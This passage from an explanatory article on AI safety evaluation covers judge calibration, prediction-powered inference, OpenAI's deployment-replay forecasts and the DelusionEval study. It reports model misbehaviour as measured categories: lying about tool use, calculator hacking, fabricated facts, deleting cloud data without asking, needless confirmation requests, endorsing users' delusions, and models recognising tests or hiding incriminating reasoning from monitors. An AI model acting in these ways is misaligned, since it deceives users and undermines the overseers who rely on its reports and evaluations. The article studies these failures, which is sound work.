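With shared calibration, the corrected difference between two targets is the difference in their observed rates divided by J. That also magnifies any difference the judge has created. If the tester measures the judge on target B and applies the result to target A, the error in A's corrected rate is

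[true rate of A × (sensitivity on A − sensitivity on B) − (1 − true rate of A) × (specificity on A − specificity on B)] ÷ J on B

Fiedler tested this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, classified each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, as leading to the right answer or not. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration. The shared correction used labels from Qwen's answers only, as if Qwen were an existing model and Gemma 3 a new one.

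| Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in points | Maths, Mistral judge | Maths, Gemma 4 judge | Biology, Mistral judge | Biology, Gemma 4 judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| True difference | +0.3 | +0.3 | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw scores | −4.6 | −3.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected, shared calibration | −8.9 | −5.7 | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected, separate calibration | −3.7 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| J on Gemma 3's answers | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
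| J on Qwen's answers | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.53 |

Gemma 3 was the better model in biology, but both judges' raw scores put Qwen well ahead. The shared correction made the error worse, and its interval for the Mistral judge (−49 to −19 points) still wrongly indicated a clear lead for Qwen. With separate calibration sets, the interval no longer ruled out a lead for Gemma, but at −64 to +53 points it was too wide to be useful.

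Anthropic and Meridian Labs both advise readers to trust differences between targets more than absolute scores. These results show that the advice depends on the judge making similar mistakes on both targets. In three of the four comparisons in the table, the raw difference was further from the truth than either model's own raw score. With the Mistral judge in biology, for example, Gemma 3's score was 6.7 points too low and Qwen's was 10.8 points too high, so the difference between them was off by 17.5 points.

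On law questions the advice worked almost perfectly with the same judge. It scored the two models at 72% and 70% when their true accuracies were 33% and 31%. Each score was 39 points too high, but the difference between them was accurate to within 0.1 points. Fiedler calls this luck, because the judge's J was very low for both models. With the Gemma 4 judge, the raw difference on law questions had the wrong sign. A tester who saw only the raw scores could not have told which comparison was accurate.

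Fiedler recommends publishing J for each target and ΔJ for each comparison, both with intervals. In biology, the intervals for ΔJ clearly excluded zero, a sign that the shared correction might be unreliable. In maths they included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a confident lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied. An interval that includes zero may just mean that the calibration set is small.

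ΔJ can also miss the problem completely, because J adds sensitivity and specificity. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge reported success rates of 46% and 60% against two equally vulnerable models. Its sensitivity was higher on the second model and its specificity was lower by the same amount, so J was 0.60 for both models and ΔJ was zero. A shared correction would nevertheless widen the 14-point gap to 23 points. Testers should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

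When failures are rare, a small difference in specificity can badly distort the corrected failure rate. Suppose two targets both fail in 0.1% of conversations, but the judge's specificity is 99% on one and 98.5% on the other. Correcting the second target's count with the first target's calibration would give a rate of 0.66%, more than six times the true rate. ΔJ is only half a point here, and the tester would need about 7,700 labelled harmless transcripts from each target to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Fiedler's intervals for ΔJ in maths were more than 20 points wide.

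A judge's error rates can also vary with the kind of reply, as the jailbreak tests showed for new attacks. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group's estimate, and then combining the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a maximum-likelihood method that includes the judge's error rates in the estimate, along with a similar version for groups. With either approach, each additional group needs its own human labels.

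### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids measuring sensitivity and specificity at all. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and a great many machine predictions. For a failure rate, the estimate is

judge's rate on all conversations − (judge's rate − human rate on the labelled sample)

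The term in brackets measures the judge's average error, called the *rectifier*. If the judge flags 1.1% of a random labelled sample and people find failures in 0.1% of it, the tester subtracts one percentage point from the judge's overall rate. The corrected estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided the labelled transcripts are a random sample from the same population as the rest.

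A bad judge still adds noise. With 500 random labels in the running example, the estimate has a standard error of 0.45 points, three times that of the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this weakness with an adjustable weight λ (lambda):

human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all conversations − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. The best value here is about 0.083, so each flag counts as roughly a twelfth of a failure, close to the judge's precision of 8%. This lowers the standard error to 0.136 points, from 0.141 with the labels alone.

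Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even the original version has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. They also showed that, for yes-or-no labels, the version with the best λ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. Fiedler's results mostly agree. With the same number of labels as the shared correction, *PPI++* estimated the difference in maths to within about a point. In biology it correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 14 or 15 points when the true lead was 4.8.

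The advantage disappears when the labelled sample has a different failure rate from the test. Calibration sets for red-teaming often contain many failures, because people learn little about a judge from transcripts without them. If half the labelled transcripts in the example were failures, the judge's missed failures would outnumber its false alarms, and the original method would add 4.5 points to the judge's rate. The developer would report a failure rate of 5.6% for a target that fails in 0.1% of conversations. As Lee and colleagues point out, the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. It is therefore the correction to use when the calibration set comes from somewhere else, while *PPI++* is the better choice for a random sample of the current test.

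### How many labels a judge can save

The small gain from *PPI++* in the example is not a fault in the method. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can do better with randomly chosen labels and yes-or-no verdicts. However many verdicts the judge gives, they can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

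where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. In the example, ρ² is 0.073 and the factor is 1.08, so the judge saves about 7% of the labels. A standard error of 0.02 points would take about 25,000 random labels without the judge and 23,100 with it.

Dorner and colleagues prove in their main theorem that if the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the target succeeds, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half. They were considering new models that may be better than any available judge. In a test of question answering, for example, a judge right 84% of the time would save at most half the labels for a model right 88% of the time.

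In a safety test, the target succeeds when it behaves safely, so a target that fails once in a thousand conversations succeeds 99.9% of the time. The judge in the example is right only 99.0% of the time, so the limit applies. It applies whenever the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the target has failures, which will usually be true when failures are rare. Dorner and colleagues also show that if the judge makes a fifth as many mistakes as the target, the same precision can take as few as a tenth as many human labels. For this target, the judge could make no more than one mistake in every 5,000 conversations.

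On two benchmarks, most of the measured savings were well below the limit. The exceptions involved strong judges assessing much weaker models, and one case in which the judge gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. The judges date from 2024, but the limit also applies to better judges unless they make fewer mistakes than the target they assess.

The theorem applies only when labels are drawn uniformly at random and the tester treats the judge as a black box, without using the content of the conversations to predict where it will err. A tester can avoid these conditions. Reading mostly flagged transcripts breaks the first, which is why 500 labels could help so much there. The limit also matters less for tasks that are much easier to check than to do, because the judge can then be more accurate than the target.

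### Spending the next dollar

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how to divide a budget between cheap and expensive ratings. If the tester chooses transcripts for labelling at random, the best share to label is

√[(cost of a judged conversation ÷ cost of a label) × E ÷ (V − E)]

For yes-or-no verdicts, E is the share of verdicts the judge gets wrong, and V is the true rate times one minus the true rate. If E is close to or larger than V, the formula no longer applies, and the tester should label everything and ignore the judge.

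The judge is useful for the jailbreak replies that Gao scored, nearly half of which were harmful, with the HarmBench classifier wrong about 10% of them. If a reply and its verdict together cost one cent, and a person paid $20 an hour takes a minute to label a reply, people should label about one reply in seven. In the one-million-conversation example, it is better to ignore the judge because E (1.0%) is larger than V (0.1%).

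The tester can do better by labelling more transcripts where the judge is likely to be wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the chance of labelling a transcript should be proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it, up to a threshold above which people should read every transcript. To keep the estimate unbiased, the tester gives more weight to labels from lightly sampled groups. If people read a quarter of the unflagged transcripts, each failure they find there counts as four.

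The judge in the example is wrong about 92% of the transcripts it flags and 0.01% of the rest. If each conversation costs $2.29, as in the cached Fable estimate, and each label costs $3.33, people should read every flagged transcript and 28% of the unflagged ones. With Haiku conversations at 35 cents each, the share of unflagged transcripts to read falls to 11%, because more of the money should go on conversations. The table shows what $100,000 would buy at the Fable price, assuming the conversations are independent.

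| Plan | Conversations | Labels | Standard error (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct the judge's rate using 500 harmless transcripts | 42,900 | 500 | 0.50 |
| Have people read everything, without a judge | 17,800 | 17,800 | 0.024 |
| Read all flagged and 28% of unflagged transcripts | 30,800 | 8,900 | 0.020 |
| Read only the flagged transcripts | 43,000 | 470 | 0.014 |

The last plan is the most precise, but it measures only the failures that the judge catches, 0.090% instead of 0.1%. A developer comparing two versions of a chatbot might accept that if the judge is likely to miss the same share of failures in both. The third plan covers all failures but is only slightly more precise than using no judge. The first spends almost everything on conversations and can't distinguish a rate of 0.1% from zero or from 1%.

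If a developer has already run the million conversations and labelled 500 flagged transcripts, spending another $10,000 on about 4,400 more conversations would leave the standard error on the detected rate at 0.013 points, while spending it on 3,000 more labels would reduce it to 0.005. Labelling all 10,890 flagged transcripts would cost about $36,000, or 1.6% of the price of the conversations, and reduce the standard error to 0.003. Running 50,000 conversations and labelling every flagged transcript would have measured the detected rate as precisely as the million conversations with 500 labels, for about $116,000 instead of $2.29 million.

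Once people have read every flagged transcript, any further money can be spent on new conversations. Having people read the new ones that are flagged adds less than four cents to the average cost of a conversation. If the new conversations cover scenarios missing from the test, they sooner become a better purchase than more labels, because labelling the old transcripts can't show how the target behaves in those scenarios.

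All these plans depend on error rates and a failure rate that the tester doesn't know at the start. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe this as a practical obstacle. They found the largest savings where some cases were much harder to judge than others. A tester can begin with a small labelled pilot and adjust the plan as results come in. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for the number of human labels a test needs, given the number of judged conversations. It warns that treating the judge's verdicts as human labels in this calculation makes a test look more sensitive than it is and leads people to collect too few labels.

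## OpenAI's replay of 1.3 million conversations: rare failures and sample size

Correcting a judge's count does not help if real users would never have the conversations it counted. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) presented *Deployment Simulation*, a test that uses no simulated user. It replays real conversations with a new model to forecast how often that model will misbehave after release.

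Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, started with ChatGPT conversations from an older model, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation at a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. A judge, which OpenAI calls a grader, scored these replies, and the share of replies it flagged was the forecast for the released model. After the release, the same judge scored the new model's real replies for comparison. If a student had asked for a doctor's letter about an invented illness, the replay would keep the student's own words and the earlier conversation.

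### Forecasting GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models. All came from people who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. The team left out business accounts, Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software, so the results describe only part of what the models do. They may also underrepresent deliberate misuse, because someone planning it might well prefer a Temporary Chat.

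The judge looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done.

The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. The main analysis uses the April forecasts. After seeing the results, the team found and corrected two errors in the baselines it was trying to beat, and both corrections made the baselines stronger.

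One baseline was a set of hard prompts that OpenAI already used in its system cards, made up of real messages that had caused earlier models to fail. The replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the real rate of a disallowed-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The hard prompts did so in 7 (54%). The 13 cases come from three releases, and only four belong to the blinded GPT-5.4 forecast. Of those four, the replay got all of them right and the hard prompts got two right.

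Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on those prompts. They therefore could not show a change, and the team counted each tie as a wrong answer. Without those three cases, the replay still does better, with 9 out of 10 correct compared with 7 out of 10 for the hard prompts.

### No better than assuming no change

The other baseline assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.2. The replay did not beat this baseline overall. The replay was closer to the real rate in 11 of 20 categories, but it did slightly worse on the registered measure, which scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the observed counts (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that the replay was better). Based on the published rates, the median error was a factor of 1.47 for the replay and 1.53 for the baseline.

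| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues emphasise the categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of these 11 categories, but in only three of the nine that changed less. Developers most need to know about the larger changes, but the team could identify those categories only after the release. A developer looking at a forecast in advance doesn't know which group a category will fall into. The no-change forecast is also, by definition, wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in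 all 11 categories with larger changes.

The replay correctly forecast some changes, including a tripling in lying about tools. Its worst miss was calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The replay forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer would have expected the behaviour to almost disappear, but it tripled. The forecast rested on three or four flagged replies from about 200,000 conversations. Chance does not explain the miss, though, because a rate of 35.2 would have produced about 70 flagged replies.

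### Where the forecast errors came from

To find the cause of such misses, the team also replayed GPT-5.4 on real conversations people had with GPT-5.4. Any gap between that replay and the real rate must come mainly from the replay's environment, such as its tools or the software that runs the model. The team then compared this replay with the original one, which used conversations from GPT-5.2. Both replays used the same model and environment, so the gap between them measures the effect of using older conversations.

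The largest errors came mostly from the environment. If the environment had been perfect, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The two kinds of error can also partly cancel out, so some of a forecast's accuracy may be luck.

The team suspects that the main fault was a difference between the replay software and the software that serves ChatGPT, and says it has since fixed the difference. Only another forecast can confirm that, and the next release did not include one. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 system card that later changes to its pipeline made it infeasible to validate the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly.

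The real rates also change over time, and in the typical category the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI changed its system prompts during those weeks, so the users may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, a forecast based on several months of old conversations may miss the current rate even if the replay is perfect. The team now thinks it should have used only the most recent conversations.

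Coding agents are harder to replay because they edit files and call outside services, and a new model can't safely repeat those actions on live systems. For 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, the team had another model imitate the tools. It gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code as it was then, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to outside services. A judge that saw a real and a replayed ending side by side mistook the replayed one for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them. The team had tuned its prompts over eight rounds, and the figure was about 42% in the system cards for two later models. On a similar measure, Petri's coding audits with real deployment materials reached 32.8%.

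### Whether the model can tell

Replayed conversations contain few of the cues that reveal a constructed test. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify whole conversations as real use or tests. Separately, it used a monitor to look for reasoning about grading or oversight.

| GPT-5.2 | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conversations classed as tests | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

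The contrast in the first row is large partly because some of the traditional tests, such as competition maths problems and coding tasks that ask for a file with a specified name, look nothing like a chat. The classifier relied heavily on such cues. Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or doing homework.

The replay in this comparison was also an easy case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks with two newer models. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original sessions. A mix of models had produced those sessions, so Astra may just mention tests more often than they did. Either way, a developer has to measure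 awareness again for each new model, even when the conversations are real.

Astra also behaved better in that replay. The judge flagged 34 of its tasks for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. If the flags are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was 57%. Astra's stated awareness of being tested therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated awareness still might.

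### One judge for the forecast and the outcome

In all these comparisons, the same judge scores the replayed conversations and the real traffic. A forecast that matches the outcome therefore shows that the replay reproduced what this judge flags in real traffic, but both counts can still be wrong.

Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10 harmless replies in every 100,000. If the model fails once per 100,000 replies in the replay and five times per 100,000 in real use, the judge will report rates of 10.9 and 14.5 per 100,000. A forecast that was one-fifth of the true rate will look only 25% too low, because false alarms make up most of both figures. Missed failures are even harder to notice, because a judge that catches only half of the failures and raises no false alarms halves both rates and leaves their ratio unchanged.

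Williams and colleagues reused judges that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, and they acknowledge that the reported rates come from these judges and may be imperfect. A judge can measure a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 directly only if its false alarm rate is well below that, which means a specificity above 99.998%. To show this, people would have to label about 176,000 harmless replies and find no false alarms. At a minute each and $20 an hour, that would cost about $59,000.

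Reading the flagged replies would take a few minutes for the forecast. For the outcome, a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 is about 250 replies in 700,000, which would take about four hours to read. This check would remove the false alarms but would not count the missed failures.

The judge also reads the model's reasoning to detect dishonesty. It counts a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew the statement was false. If a new model's reasoning reveals less, the measured rate will fall in both the forecast and the outcome, even if the model fabricates just as often. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. This probably matters less for deleted data, which shows up in the record of the model's actions.

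### Failures too rare to appear

A replay can also find nothing because it is too small. If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance that N independent conversations contain none is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

upper limit = 3 ÷ N

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A tester who finds no failures in 200,000 conversations can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.5 per 100,000, or one in about 67,000. This assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches half, the limit doubles.

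OpenAI doesn't expect its replay to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 200,000 conversations. The table gives the chances for a failure that occurs once in ten million.

| Conversations replayed | Chance of at least one failure |
|---:|---:|
| 200,000 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% |
| 10,000,000 | 63% |
| 30,000,000 | 95% |

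A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen about 100 times a day on a service that handles a billion conversations daily. Replaying 30 million conversations at one cent each would cost $300,000 and find about three such failures. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 100,000 would mix those three with about 300 false alarms.

Finding an unknown kind of failure takes more data than counting a known one. The team also had an automated audit search 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misalignment, and it found none. The team assumed that the audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. On those assumptions, the result rules out only new kinds more common than about 2.9 per 100,000 conversations, nearly seven times the limit that 3 ÷ N would give. There is little evidence that such an audit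 works. Applied in retrospect to a replay of GPT-5.1, it would have caught calculator hacking, but that is a single, fairly common behaviour.

Even the judge's sensitivity is hard to check for the most serious failures. The top severity level in OpenAI's coding replays is for misbehaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan, and only false positives and artificial test cases have ever triggered it. Neither Astra nor Sol triggered it in the 54,218 tasks, which gives an upper limit of about 5.5 per 100,000 tasks if the judge would recognise a real case.

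### Oversampling and reweighting

A tester can find more failures by replaying more of the conversations most likely to cause them, and can then weight the results to match real use. Suppose one conversation in a hundred asks for help with an official document, and the model fails in one in a thousand of those. That is one such failure per 100,000 conversations, so a random sample of 200,000 would contain about two. If document requests make up half the sample instead, it will contain about 100. Because these requests are 50 times as common in the sample as in real use, each failure is counted as one fiftieth. The estimate is still one per 100,000, but its standard error falls from about 70% of the estimate to 10%.

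Even if the other 100,000 conversations, on every other subject, contain no failures, the 3 ÷ N rule means the failure rate on those subjects could still be as high as about three per 100,000, three times the rate just measured. Oversampling makes the estimate precise for risks the tester has thought of, but estimates for other risks remain as uncertain as before, or become slightly more so.

Testers can also oversample the model's replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity to create a less safe version of it. They sample replies to a given message from that version and weight each harmful one by

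probability of the reply from the real model ÷ probability from the unsafe version

A harmful reply counts as a thousandth of a failure if the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to write it as the real model is. This technique, called *importance sampling*, needs far fewer samples than waiting for the real model to fail. But it requires the exact probability of each reply, which outside testers often can't get, and it will underestimate the failure rate if the unsafe version rarely fails in the ways the real model does. A related method searches for inputs that trigger a rare output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, this method often finds no such input and so estimates the probability as zero.

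### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A model that refuses a request once might comply on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures that a test has not yet produced. They estimate each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of requests.

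If p is the elicitation probability that one request in n exceeds, their method assumes that for large n

−ln(−ln p) = c + k × ln n

They fit this line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it. Along the line, every tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability p above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. Then −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of two thirds. Another tenfold increase lowers it to 3.1, so one request in 10,000 should have a probability above about 4.6%, and one in 100,000 above about 13%. They could thus use a test of 1,000 requests to predict that some unseen request would elicit the behavior about one time in eight.

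Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across more settings, including tests with only 100 requests, this fell to 72%. Forecasts in those settings were too low 34% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but without a forecast, finding no failures in 900 requests would only put an upper limit on the failure rate.

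Most of these experiments calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, so they didn't need a judge. If a judge had scored the replies, the ten highest probabilities would tend to include the requests whose replies the judge most often misclassifies, and those errors would carry into the forecast. The requests for each substance also came from a single prompt to one model. The method predicts the results of more requests of the same kind, and Jones and colleagues did not test it on other kinds.

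### What a replay leaves out

Deployment Simulation has the same limit, because it can only replay what people have already asked. People may ask for different things when they have a new tool or a more capable model, and attackers will adapt their approach to the new model. The team's results cover a series of fairly similar chat models, and the team warns against assuming that the forecasts would stay accurate after a large jump in capability.

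Replay also can't show how the user would have reacted, because the new model writes only one reply. Simulated users do respond, though the τ-bench studies found that they respond differently from people. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. That result was preliminary and concerned average rates, so it doesn't rule out failures that build up through the new model's own replies, such as gradually encouraging a user's delusion.

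### Replays without a company's logs

Few people outside OpenAI can replay its users' conversations, so the team tried a public substitute, WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, from users who got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to publication. The team had three GPT-5 models answer the last message in 100,000 of them. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

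That result is useful given that the data is free and two or three years old, but some forecasts were much less accurate than the average suggests. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11. Errors were far larger for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to tools and long tasks, which WildChat mostly lacks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

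Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often a judge found anything wrong with their replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models also had published Petri scores, and the two rankings correlated at 0.97. This is surprising, since Petri invents high-stakes scenarios while WildChat is mostly everyday chat. Both rankings may reflect a general tendency to behave safely. Sheahan and Carroll's more cautious explanation is that common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, also largely determine Petri's overall score. In that case, a good overall score would be weak evidence about rare, serious failures such as sabotage.

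Researchers can also ask people for their conversations. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected chat logs from 18 people who reported psychological harm linked to their chatbot use, such as delusional thinking. They selected 589 stretches of conversation, most no longer than 20 messages, in which the chatbot did things such as endorse a delusion or declare love for the user. The model under test answers each user message in turn, with the original conversation up to that message as context.

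This is oversampling without the weights, so the results can't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The selection also distorts comparisons with the original chatbot. By the study's definition, 86.2% of the original replies were delusional. When Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o, which had written most of them, the figure was 50.3%. Some of that drop was inevitable, because the team had chosen passages where the original replies were bad, and a second attempt by the same model will often be better. The original app may also have used a system prompt or memories of earlier chats that the replay lacks. GPT-5.4's 15.6% is a large improvement on either figure, but 50.3% is the fairer comparison.

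The judge agreed with human labels 77.9% of the time (kappa 0.57), so small differences between models mean little. The results also come from only 18 people and may reflect their particular troubles, although leaving out any one of them did not reverse the main comparisons between models.

Moore and colleagues limited passages to 20 messages, partly because they could not reliably anonymise longer ones. When they added 350 earlier messages in a separate analysis, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The short passages that are safe to share therefore understate the problem in the long conversations where these users came to harm.
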